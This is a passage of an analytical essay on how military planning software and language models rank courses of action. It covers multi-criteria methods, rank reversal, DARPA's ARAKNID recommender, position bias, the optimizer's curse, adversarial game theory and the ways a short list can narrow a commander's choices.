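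Many commanders would prefer R, the only plan of the three without a 0 on any criterion, but no setting of the weights would rank it first. If the software instead ranked plans by their worst score, R would come first with 0.45, and P and Q would tie at 0.

Showing the whole Pareto front would also reveal R, but the front is often too large for a short list. If 100 plans have random, independent scores on two criteria, an average of about five are non-dominated. With six criteria, the average is about 59. Real criteria are often related, which changes these numbers, but a system with many criteria usually needs another rule to narrow the front to a handful of plans.

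### When an extra option changes the order

People often find it hard to state weights directly. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts instead compare two criteria at a time. An expert might judge lethality five times as important as range. Six criteria make 15 pairs, and the method calculates the weights that best fit all the judgments. It also checks whether the judgments are consistent. For example, if lethality is twice as important as speed and speed is three times as important as range, lethality should be about six times as important as range. The experts then compare the options in pairs on each criterion, which gives every option a share of that criterion's total. Each option's final score is the weighted sum of its shares.

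TOPSIS, short for "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution", ranks options by distance. It puts the scores on a common scale, applies the weights, and constructs two imaginary options, one with the best score found on each criterion and one with the worst. An option's closeness is:

distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

In the evacuation, the imaginary best plan scores (0.90, 0.80, 0.95) and the imaginary worst scores (0.70, 0.50, 0.60). With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, plan B is 0.122 from the worst and 0.092 from the best, so its closeness is 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.092), or 0.57.

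*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) uses both methods to rank threats in simulated air defence. The system compares nine types of target, such as bombers, cruise missiles and surveillance aircraft, on range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack, and ranks ballistic missiles first. However, the article gives two conflicting sets of weights. Intent has a weight of 0.15 in one and 0.0085 in the other, so a reader can't tell how much a target's intent affected the result.

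In both methods, an option's score depends partly on which other options are in the set. This can cause rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. In the evacuation example, adding or removing the dominated plan D is enough to cause it. The table uses weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the experts' AHP comparisons assumed to match the ratios between the scores.

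| Method | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B 0.74, C 0.73, A 0.68 | B 0.74, C 0.73, A 0.68, D 0.62 |
| AHP | B 0.348, C 0.341, A 0.312 | C 0.271, B 0.268, A 0.244, D 0.217 |
| TOPSIS | B 0.57, C 0.48, A 0.37 | C 0.64, B 0.63, A 0.48, D 0.39 |

D comes last under every method, yet including it moves the helicopters (C) ahead of the armoured vehicles (B) under AHP and TOPSIS. In AHP, D takes a large share of the safety total, which shrinks B's lead over C on safety, but almost none of the speed total, where C is strong. In TOPSIS, D sets a new worst speed, and C gains most from being far from it. The plain weighted sum keeps B first because the scores are fixed in advance. Adding D could change that order if the software rescaled the scores to fit the available plans.

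Some defenders of AHP accept rank reversal because a thing's value can depend on how many similar things are available. That may be true of purchases, but it's hard to see why the option of walking should make helicopters better than armoured vehicles. A common variant of AHP divides each score by the best score on that criterion. It would keep B first here because D doesn't have the sole best score on any criterion.

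Rank reversal matters more when the commander can't see all the options. D might be an option that the software scored but didn't display. If an officer later deleted D because the civilians couldn't walk that far, the top two plans would switch places and the commander couldn't see why.

### The ARAKNID recommender

A research system from the early 2020s combined several of these methods. It came from a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help commanders choose among sensors and weapons belonging to different services. The programme's web page, *ACK*, lists the rapid comparison of options among its main challenges and mentions borrowing methods from e-commerce. It also says units could offer an effect, such as disabling a radar, without revealing how they would achieve it. Some of the opacity was therefore meant to protect secret capabilities.

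DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) reports that in a live demonstration that year, the programme's software analysed thousands of options and recommended one "play" to an air commander facing cruise missiles. Raytheon BBN built ARAKNID, one of the programme's systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Raytheon Technologies, DARPA to Enter Cross-Domain Software Project's Second Phase* (2020) quotes the company's president promising that the next version would explain its recommendations to commanders.

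Bajenaru, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender System Metaheuristic for Optimizing Decision-Making Computation*, describe how ARAKNID ranked plans. A user requests an effect on a target, such as neutralising three aircraft. The software fills in plan templates with the available forces and checks conditions such as fuel. It then ranks the plans on six metrics:

- goal achievement, the probability of producing the requested effect
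- risk, the likelihood of losing friendly forces
- opportunity cost, the effect on the forces left in reserve
- timeliness, how closely the plan meets its time limits
- collateral damage, including harm to civilians
- constraint violations, meaning broken rules that require a waiver, such as overriding a less important mission

The last metric lowers a plan's score but does not exclude the plan, so a commander may see a highly ranked option that still needs permission.

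Bajenaru and colleagues added a recommender that orders plans by four further measures. Preference is a weighted sum of a plan's metrics, with weights that the user enters or the system infers from the type of request. Optimality depends on how the plan compares with the Pareto front. For diversity, the recommender starts from one top plan and searches for others that differ from it and from each other in both the forces they use and their scores. Feedback is a prediction of how the user would rate the plan, based mainly on earlier choices and results.

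These measures can conflict. In a sample rescue request, the recommender evaluates 100 plans to locate someone and shows ten. The first four use a drone, a satellite, a ship and a network analyst. The fourth plan has a goal achievement of only 0.30, whereas the sixth, which uses another ship, has 0.88. The commander gives goal achievement the largest weight, 0.38, and under the commander's weights the sixth plan would rank above the fourth. The recommender probably placed the fourth plan higher for diversity, since it is the only one of the ten that relies on a computer network. A commander who assumed that the list ran from best to worst would misread it.

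The balance between the measures depends on their weights. Bajenaru and colleagues fixed the weight of preference at 22% and raised the weight of feedback in steps from 0% to 33%. As they raised it, the lists generally did worse on optimality and diversity.

They also say they prefer a short list of highly relevant plans to a longer and possibly less targeted one, which means favouring precision over recall. Suppose 30 of the 100 plans are good and all ten on the screen are among them. Precision is then 100%, but recall is only 33%, because the commander never sees the other 20 good plans. This may be the right choice for someone with seconds to decide, but it means treating the loss of good alternatives as minor.

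The same recommender had a second job, which was to prune the search before the system worked out any plans in full. ARAKNID needed about 9.8 milliseconds to work out a plan, so 5,000 plans would take 49 seconds. The recommender estimated which combinations of forces looked promising, and the system worked out only those. Bajenaru and colleagues tested this in two settings and compared the results with a version that worked out every plan:

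| Setting | Reduction in computing time | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with randomly generated plans | 91.7% | 9.1% |
| ARAKNID itself, with a simpler recommender | 87.5% | 9.5% |

The 9.1% shortfall applies when the recommender pursues optimality alone. When it used all four measures, scores fell much further, which Bajenaru and colleagues attribute to the other measures' focus on the user's experience. The 9.5% shortfall applies to three of the four estimating rules they tried in ARAKNID: those that favoured the closest forces, the least busy forces, or a mixture of considerations. The fourth rule, which favoured the forces most likely to succeed against the enemy, fell short by 13.6%.

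The averages also don't show how often pruning removed the best plan, or how bad the worst case was. An average shortfall of 9% could mean a slightly weaker plan every time or a much weaker one occasionally. The tests assumed that the enemy doesn't react and that actions always have their predicted results, so the "best possible" score was the best only under those assumptions.

Later work produces longer lists of options but gives less public detail about how they are ranked. *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations* (Poddar et al., 2025) describes a method that generates up to 20 deliberately different plans for five agents with 100 tasks, which takes about 50 minutes. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in the Air Force's DASH experiments, two companies' tools ranked their thousands of recommendations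 by the situation and the commander's intent. That description does not show whether the tools used a weighted sum, a learned model or a language model's judgement.

### Learning the order from past choices

ARAKNID's feedback measure can produce a ranking from users' behaviour without anybody setting weights. In one scheme that Bajenaru and colleagues suggest, the plan a user chooses gets 5 stars out of 5, and the plans the user saw but ignored get 2. A model then learns to predict how a given type of user would rate a given plan. In their tests, a rating of 3 or more counted as a success. A plan the user almost chose would therefore get the same rating as a terrible one, and both would count as failures.

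A plan that never appears on the screen cannot be chosen, so it never receives a rating of 5. The model must estimate its rating from similar plans, and few plans resemble an unusual one. If the estimate is low, the plan stays off the screen and the model gets no data that could correct the estimate.

Small advantages can also become permanent among the plans that are displayed. Suppose two plans are equally good, but busy users pick whichever is listed first 60% of the time. If a plan is rated 5 when picked and 2 when not, the first plan will average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and the second 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. The first plan then appears to be better, so the system keeps it on top.

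*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines such feedback loops in software that selects reports for intelligence analysts. If analysts tend to open the top reports, and the software treats each opening as a sign of quality, a whole community of analysts can end up reading about the same topic. Analysts also influence which intelligence an agency collects next, so a biased selection of reports can lead to biased collection. Contrary evidence may then be missing from every database.

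Stray considers the effect of list position fairly easy to correct, because engineers can estimate how often users would open an item regardless of its place. The harder problem is that opening a report, or choosing a plan, is only a rough sign of its value. Giving users more settings helps little, since few people use them and people rarely notice their own biases. Stray's main remedy is to have skilled people regularly rate samples of the output against an established standard of quality, and to train the ranking on those ratings. This is expensive, and it could make the software at most as unbiased as a careful human analyst.

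For plans, the raters would also need to see some that the software had left out, or their ratings would have the same gap as the users' choices. ARAKNID's design offers another partial solution. Its feedback can include simulation results, and a simulator can test plans that no commander has seen, although the ranking then reflects the simulator's errors instead of the users' habits.

AI agents that read each other's recommendations can produce the same loop without human users. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 13 language models to repeat a well-known experiment on music popularity. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups of agents worked independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in some of these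 groups the most recommended songs came first on the list.

In the groups with popularity-ordered lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. Parallel groups with the same model and songs often ended up with different favourites. The average model departed from its independent judgement about four times as far as people did in the original experiment, though the comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. A song's appeal is more a matter of taste than a plan's feasibility is, but a military network in which agents use earlier agents' rankings would have the same structure, and agreement among its agents might only reflect which plan the first ones favoured.

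### Ranking by language model

A language model can rank plans without any visible formula. It can score each plan separately, compare plans in pairs, or read the whole list and pick the best. COA-GPT, which the U.S. Army took to a large exercise in California in July 2026, helps soldiers generate and compare plans. A tool of this kind could easily leave the comparison to the model as well. When a model reads several plans together, its choice can depend on their order.

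*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could choose the sounder of two plans for a machine-learning experiment. Each pair consisted of one of 1,858 plans from published papers and a copy with one serious flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. The model saw each pair twice, once in each order. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 66% of the time but was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs, so swapping the order changed its choice in about 46% of them.

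The strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, and the order changed their choice in somewhere between 14% and 20%. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that models found easy, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary mix of pairs. About one pair in seven also seems to be invalid, according to their human reviewers.

When the models made mistakes, they tended to favour flawed plans that were more specific, more explicit about their weaknesses or closer to common practice. In one case, a model preferred a plan with a known defect because the plan disclosed it, while the alternative left the procedure unspecified. If models judge military plans the same way, they might rank a plan with exact timings and a conventional structure above a sounder plan that is described more vaguely.

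In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in multiple-choice exams. They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured the change in each model's accuracy. The gap between the best and worst positions was 56.9 percentage points for one very small model, but 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 when it was asked in English to reason step by step. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no bias. The bias was often larger in other languages than in English. For example, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

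The two results are compatible. Exam questions have a clear right answer, and a model that can answer the question can pick it out anywhere on the list, but order can affect the choice more when two plans are nearly identical. Li and colleagues also measured average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change if the gains and losses cancel out. A commander receives one ranking for one decision, so the rate of individual changes is more relevant.

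In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) measured that rate in models built to make quick decisions without writing out any reasoning. When they shuffled the options, the small open model Qwen3-8B changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17% with 20. Most changes were among the few options the model rated highest when it scored each one alone. Changes were far more common when those scores showed that the model was unsure. The model's stated confidence in its final choice stayed above 90% in either case, so displaying that confidence would not have warned the user.

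To correct for the effect of order, Huang and colleagues have the model score each option alone, keep the top few, and then compare those in several arrangements so that each one occupies every position once. This removed the effect completely on models that always give the same response to the same input. Accuracy stayed close to that of a slower method that rotates the full list, but fell a few points behind on questions that required reasoning, because the first step more often eliminated the right answer. The method makes the final ranking fairer, but its first step can eliminate a good plan before that ranking takes place.

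Language models can also choose less accurately from longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) gave models, mostly small open ones, between 5 and 160 candidate answers to questions in areas such as medical diagnosis. As the list grew, accuracy fell steadily and the models increasingly picked candidates near the beginning. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text reduced accuracy far less, so the difficulty seems to come from comparing many options and not simply from reading a long prompt. At 160 candidates, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when the model compared candidates in small groups and then compared the winners, or when it judged several shuffled lists and combined the results. A language model asked to rank DASH-2's 300 or so solutions to a problem in a single pass might well overlook the later ones.

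A verdict that changes when the two candidates swap places can also warn that the original verdict is unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four AI judges' verdicts with reference answers. When a judge kept its verdict after the swap, the original verdict had been right 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the original had been right 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. A planning tool could run each comparison in both orders and mark two plans as tied when the results disagree.

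## What it means to call a recommended option optimal

Developers often describe the first option on a list as optimal, as Park and colleagues do in their South Korean design. In mathematics the word has an exact meaning, which is narrower than the everyday one. An option is optimal when no other permitted option has a better score. Option x* is optimal if it satisfies the constraints and

f(m(x*)) ≥ f(m(x))

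for every option x in the option space that satisfies them too. Here m(x) stands for the results that a predictive model gives for option x, and f is the objective function, which turns those results into a score. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal relative to an option space, a model, an objective function and a set of constraints. A change to any of the four can make a different option optimal.

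### How a correct optimum can be the wrong choice

Suppose a convoy has to bring ammunition to an artillery battery, and a program looks for the quickest route. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists route planning over known terrain among the military tasks where software can compute an optimum without ambiguity. The program uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that provably finds the shortest path through a network, and returns a route of 95 minutes. No route on its map is quicker, but the convoy may still be on the wrong road, for any of these reasons:

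- The option space is incomplete. A forestry track would take 70 minutes, but it isn't on the map.
- The model is wrong. The travel times assume a clear road, and refugees have filled it.
- The objective function leaves something out. Another route takes 110 minutes but stays out of range of enemy artillery, and the program counts only minutes.
- A constraint is out of date. The database gives a bridge's limit as 40 tonnes, and shelling has reduced it to 20.

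In all four cases the software works exactly as its designers intended.

A poor objective function can be the hardest of these to notice, because the program is doing what someone asked for. The Oxford philosopher Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives an example from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers had it maximise the probability of winning and ignore the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. The margin matters little in Go, but a commander might gladly give up one percentage point to end a battle with most of the brigade intact.

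A recommendation can have three kinds of error. Search error is the gap between the best option in the program's description of the problem and the option the program found, such as ARAKNID's shortfall of about 9%. Model error arises when the options, constraints or predictions in that description don't match the world. Objective error arises when the score doesn't match what the commander wants. A faster computer reduces only search error.

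### Proved, bounded and best so far

Even within the program's own description, the evidence that an option is "best" can vary greatly. Suppose a truck can carry 10 tonnes, and four pallets are waiting. Pallet A weighs 6 tonnes and has a value of 30, B weighs 5 and has a value of 24, C weighs 5 and has a value of 23, and D weighs 4 and has a value of 16.

A simple program loads the pallet with the most value per tonne, then the next one that fits. It takes A and D, for a total value of 46. This load is only the best found so far.

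The program can then work out an upper limit on the value of any load. If the crew could cut pallets up, the best load would be all of A and four fifths of B, worth 30 + 19.2 = 49.2. Allowing cuts can't lower the best value, and all the values are whole numbers, so no load of whole pallets is worth more than 49. The program's load of 46 is therefore at most 3 short of the best.

The program searches further and finds B and C together, worth 47. Once it has ruled out all the other combinations, 47 is a proven optimum. Four pallets give only 16 combinations, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion, so good solvers use bounds like the one above to discard large groups of combinations without checking each one.

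The Swedish program that places platoons stops when its search stalls, so its top placement is the best found so far, with no bound on how far it falls short of the best possible score. A language model that writes three plans and recommends one provides less assurance, since it may not have scored the plans at all. A screen that labels all these results "optimal" hides this difference. A label such as "within 6% of the best possible score" would be more informative, though it would still not show how well the option would work in battle.

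### The optimizer's curse

Even if the objective function is right and each of the model's estimates is correct on average, the top score will usually be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave the effect its name.

Take a simulator that scores plans, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of its scores are then within 10 points of a plan's true worth. Suppose every plan is truly worth 50. Some plans will score above 50 by luck and others below, and the program recommends whichever had the most luck. The expected top score is 50 + 10e, where e is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

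| Plans scored | e | Expected top score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 50 |

A system that tries more plans will thus display a higher score even if its recommendation is no better.

Real plans differ in worth, which weakens the effect, but it is still larger than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their original simulation and gives new figures for three options. If the options are truly worth 40, 50 and 60 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the chosen option will on average turn out 5.4 points worse than its score, not 2.2 as in the original article. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are 20 points apart, the average shortfall drops to 2.1 points and the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time.

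The statistician Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't mean that the decision is bad. If nothing distinguishes the plans except their scores, and all the scores are equally noisy, the top-scoring plan is still the best bet.

A worse plan can win when the plans come from different sources. Suppose a staff writes a single plan that is truly worth 60. The simulator will score it 60 on average, but it will nearly always lose to the highest-scoring of 1,000 machine plans that are all truly worth 50. Simulating the winner again with fresh random draws would expose the problem, because its new score would average 50. Repeating the simulation doesn't help with model error. If the simulator underestimates enemy air defences, it will overrate the helicopter plan every time.

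Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each score with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a plan before seeing its score. Suppose the true worths of plans have a mean of M and a standard deviation of T, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of S. The corrected estimate is:

M + k × (score − M), where k = T² / (T² + S²)

With M = 50, T = 5 and S = 10, k is 25/125, or 0.2. A score of 82 shrinks to 50 + 0.2 × 32 = 56.4. If all plans are truly equal, as in the table, T and k are both 0, and every score shrinks to 50.

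When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can also change the order of the options. Suppose an unusual plan scores 80 with an error of 20, and a familiar one scores 62 with an error of 5. With the same prior, the unusual plan's score shrinks to about 52 and the familiar plan's to 56, so the familiar plan moves ahead.

The formula assumes that the worths and errors are normally distributed, that the errors are independent and average zero, and that someone knows M, T and S. The prior matters a great deal. With T = 20 instead of 5, the score of 82 would shrink only to about 76. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so when someone has selected the results. They evaluated their correction at Meta, and a company that runs many experiments can estimate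 a prior from its past results. No army has comparable records of river crossings. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of Smith and Winkler's work, also pointed out that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Still, a rough prior is probably better than taking the top score at face value, which amounts to assuming that T is very large.

### An enemy who reacts

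In war, the quality of a plan also depends on what the enemy does, and the enemy is trying to make the plan fail. Quality is therefore not the fixed quantity, known or unknown, assumed so far. Suppose a force can attack in the north or the south, and the enemy can guard only one side properly. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
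| Attack north | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Attack south | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose intelligence reports that the enemy is guarding the south. A program that treats the enemy's position as fixed will recommend attacking in the north, which has a 90% chance of success and is provably the best reply to an enemy in the south. If the enemy expects this recommendation and moves north, the chance of success falls to 20%.

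If each side chooses without seeing the other's choice and their interests are exactly opposed, then under game theory the attacker should instead choose at random, going north with probability 4/11 and south with probability 7/11. The chance of success is then about 52% whichever side the enemy guards, and no other rule guarantees more. A fixed plan guarantees at most 30%.

This best strategy chooses among plans at random, so it can't appear as an entry on a ranked list of plans. A system that followed it would sometimes put the attack with the lower predicted score first, which a commander might take for a fault. But a system that always ranks the same plan first in the same situation is easy to exploit once the enemy has a copy of it, or enough past examples to imitate it. Ogîgău-Neamțiu observes that capable adversaries study their opponents' methods and deliberately break the patterns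 that statistical predictions depend on. The Swedish program can't represent such behaviour because its enemy keeps to fixed routes.

In COA-Bench, the set of synthetic planning tests, Vidra and colleagues measured a mild form of the problem. They kept one friendly plan fixed in each of 50 scenarios and varied how the enemy chose its reply. The friendly side won 92% of the simulated battles when the enemy used a single random plan, and 82% when the enemy drew eight plans and used the highest-scoring one. The friendly side's advantage was still shrinking when the enemy drew 16. The software scored each enemy plan without considering the friendly plan, so the enemy picked a strong plan but not necessarily the best counter to the friendly one. A reply tailored to the friendly plan could lower the friendly side's win rate further.

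Vidra and colleagues also had AI agents criticise and revise the friendly plans. The revised version won the final selection in 76% of scenarios, but the revisions had no clear effect on the pressure from the enemy's best reply.

*Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a conceptual design for a US Navy system that would work through second- and third-order effects before recommending a plan. Any such system would need accurate information about the enemy's options and aims as well as its own side's, and a mistake in that information would be another model error.

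### Robust and satisfactory plans

Ogîgău-Neamțiu sorts military decisions by how much the decision-maker knows. Under certainty, as with the flight of a shell, software can compute the optimum. Under risk, as with equipment failures, outcomes vary but past data give usable probabilities, so software can compute the option that is best on average. Under uncertainty, nobody reliably knows the possible outcomes or their probabilities. He argues that uncertainty dominates military operations because opponents hide, deceive and adapt.

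Other standards of choice may then suit a commander better than optimality. The brigade commander at the river, for example, might face these chances of success, which depend on facts the staff can't establish in time:

| Plan | Enemy reserve stays put | Reserve moves to the river | Bridge is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast assault over the bridge | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Two crossings at once | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
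| Slow crossing upstream | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the staff gives the three situations probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the fast assault has the best average, 0.81. A commander who looks only at the worst case would choose the upstream crossing. One who wants to limit regret would choose the two crossings, because that plan is never more than 0.20 below the best plan for the situation that arises, while the fast assault can be 0.50 below.

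In robust decision-making, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed for problems with deep uncertainty, analysts run each plan through many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails, without first agreeing on probabilities. If the two bad situations here are equally likely, the fast assault has a better average than the two crossings only when the chance that the reserve stays put is above about 65%. That threshold may be more useful to a commander than being told that the fast assault is optimal, because an intelligence officer can say whether 65% sounds right.

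The economist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding standard in the 1950s. He argued that people with limited time and information often satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. If "good enough" means at least an even chance in every situation, the two crossings and the upstream crossing both pass, and the commander can take whichever the staff thinks of first. Experienced commanders often seem to work similarly. Ogîgău-Neamțiu cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that they recognise a familiar type of situation, think of one plan and run through it in their heads, rather than comparing several plans.

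These standards also have weaknesses. The worst case depends on which futures the analysts include, and adding an unlikely disaster can change the choice. The result of satisficing depends on the order of the search and on a threshold that someone has to set. Klein's experts can choose badly when a situation only looks familiar. Software can apply any of these standards, provided that someone decides which one to use. A program can search for the plan with the smallest regret as easily as for the one with the highest average.

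### Comparisons with human planners

Optimisation can be useful even with an imperfect model. Human staffs also rely on rough predictions and some notion of success, and they seldom write them down. Software can apply the same criteria to the fortieth plan as to the first, while tired officers may not, and it can recalculate when the situation changes. The strongest argument for optimisation is that it can help planners discover new options. Harradon and colleagues argue that AI can consider far more options than a staff can, so planners can explore more alternatives in the same time. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the US Air Force's DASH experiments, gives the example of a bomber with several possible approaches, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling and jamming. He says in the U.S. Air Force account that machines can work out many such combinations and keep options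 open as events develop.

DASH-3 is the published comparison most favourable to AI tools. The best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as those of the human planners, who came from the American, Canadian and British forces. The tools took less than a minute and the people took about 19 minutes. The design favoured the software in some ways. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and people under time pressure forgot some of it. According to Breaking Defense, one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

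"Viable" is also a modest standard. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains it as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, and two plans that are feasible in this sense can differ widely in quality. The comparison also sets the best tool against the human planners as a group. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools, and the best of seven will tend to look better than it is, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the average tool's result would be a fairer comparison with the human one.

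People and machines were closer in accuracy in the earlier rounds. In DASH-1, according to Breaking Defense, people with AI aids produced three times as many valid solutions, and the machines made errors at about the human rate. The DASH-2 summary on the Air University website also describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. But at equal accuracy, a tool that produces many more plans also produces more bad ones. If it offers 300 solutions and 90% are valid, 30 are invalid. Breaking Defense also notes that the errors in DASH-2 were subtle, and catching subtle errors takes more expertise.

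Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college on mission analysis, the step before planning. Fourteen students did the work by hand in about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of labour. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set the agents up, or four hours of labour. Assessors rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. However, a scale of equivalence treats the human briefing as the ideal, so it can't reflect improvements on it. A single trial with one group on each side also can't show how much of the difference came from the people involved.

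Mission analysis matters for optimality because it supplies the constraints and aims that later steps take as given. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis in ten invented scenarios, each a packet of ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a good analysis, and the best model met 62% of them. An optimiser that relied on such an analysis could recommend an option that is optimal only for the wrong constraints or aims.

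In the same test, four expert planners graded the same work, and their agreement was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. This is a reason for caution about any single standard of quality. An AI judge agreed with the panel about as well as another planner would have.

Faculty panels at the US Army War College gave language models the college's comprehensive examination in strategy. ChatGPT and Gemini each earned an A-minus, and no examiner failed any of the commercial models. But according to Military Strategy Magazine, language models in separate experiments with staff officers at the college lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Fluent answers about strategy are therefore weak evidence that a plan's distances and timings are right. A more direct test would be to play finished human and machine plans against officers who are free to react,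 and have judges score the results without knowing who wrote which plan.

### Good plans that look bad

All these comparisons rely on experts to recognise a good plan. In his chapter, Simpson argues that the most valuable machine-generated plans may be the ones experts would reject, a property he calls unpredictable brilliance.

His example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, recalled thinking it was simply bad. Later commentators saw it as the move that won the game.

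Simpson expects the same from military software. A system might recommend sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry, because it has calculated that there are almost no enemy infantry in the streets and that the tank's speed will dislodge the enemy before it can fortify the far side. The commander sees only a plan that looks likely to lose a tank. Simpson argues that a surprising plan is, by definition, one that people judge riskier than their own. The commander can't tell beforehand whether that judgement is right, or afterwards, because nobody will have tried the alternative. The commander can only go by the system's general record. Simpson concludes that if the armed forces know that the system does better, commanders have a duty to follow it, and responsibility shifts towards the institutions that approved it.

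Much depends on that "if". AlphaGo had exact rules, an undisputed way to tell who won, and a vast number of practice games under the same conditions. As Simpson acknowledges, training can't reproduce a real enemy, who will also adapt during the war. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match, it also made moves that baffled the commentators, but those moves were mistakes.

The optimizer's curse adds to the doubt, since a strange plan may be at the top of a list because of a flaw in the simulator. Suppose 1 in 100 strange plans that experts consider bad is in fact excellent, and the simulator gives a high score to 90% of the excellent ones and 5% of the others. Of 10,000 such plans, 90 excellent ones and 495 poor ones will score highly, so a strange plan with a high score has about a 15% chance of being excellent. If the simulator gives a high score to only 0.5% of the poor plans, the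 chance rises to about 65%. The chance therefore depends heavily on how often the simulator overrates strange plans, and developers are likely to know its error rate least well for these plans, because most simulator data comes from conventional operations.

In simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat human pilots 5–0, partly by firing its gun while flying straight at the opponent. Human pilots avoid this because they might collide, and training rules forbid it. It can be hard to tell whether such a tactic is a real discovery or works only in a simulator, with perfect information and no fear of a crash. Ogîgău-Neamțiu calls the second possibility overfitting to simulation.

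Simpson holds that a commander can judge a surprising plan only by the system's overall reliability. That seems too pessimistic where the plan depends on a fact that someone can check. If the commander learns that the tank plan assumes almost no enemy infantry in the town, he or she can send a drone or a patrol to look.

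## How a short list affects the commander's judgment

A commander can send a drone to check a surprising plan only if the system shows the plan. If the system leaves out a good plan, the commander can reason faultlessly about the others and still choose a worse one. This problem is separate from trusting machines too much, although people who write about military AI often treat it as an example of that. The usual remedies for misplaced trust do little to solve it.

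### One river crossing, four mistakes

Suppose the brigade would do best to ford the river upstream, and planning software is helping its commander to choose. The brigade could still end up on the bridge in at least four ways:

1. Automation bias. The screen shows both plans and recommends the bridge. A new drone photograph shows explosives under it, but the commander follows the recommendation anyway.
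2. Anchoring. The screen gives the bridge assault an 80% chance of success. From the staff's reports alone the commander would have said 40%, but the 80% pulls the estimate up to 60%, just above the ford's 55%.
3. Framing. The screen reports that the ford would cost 10 of the brigade's 100 tanks and that the bridge assault would save 88 of them. The bridge costs two more tanks, but it sounds better.
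4. Option narrowing. The software's map has no fords. The screen shows three bridge plans, with accurate figures and neutral wording, and the commander picks the best of them.

A commander with no biases would notice the explosives, discount the 80% and count the tanks, but would still miss the ford because it isn't on the map. Training in scepticism might help with the explosives. Writing down an estimate before looking at the screen would help with the 80%, and stating both plans' losses in the same way would help with the tanks.

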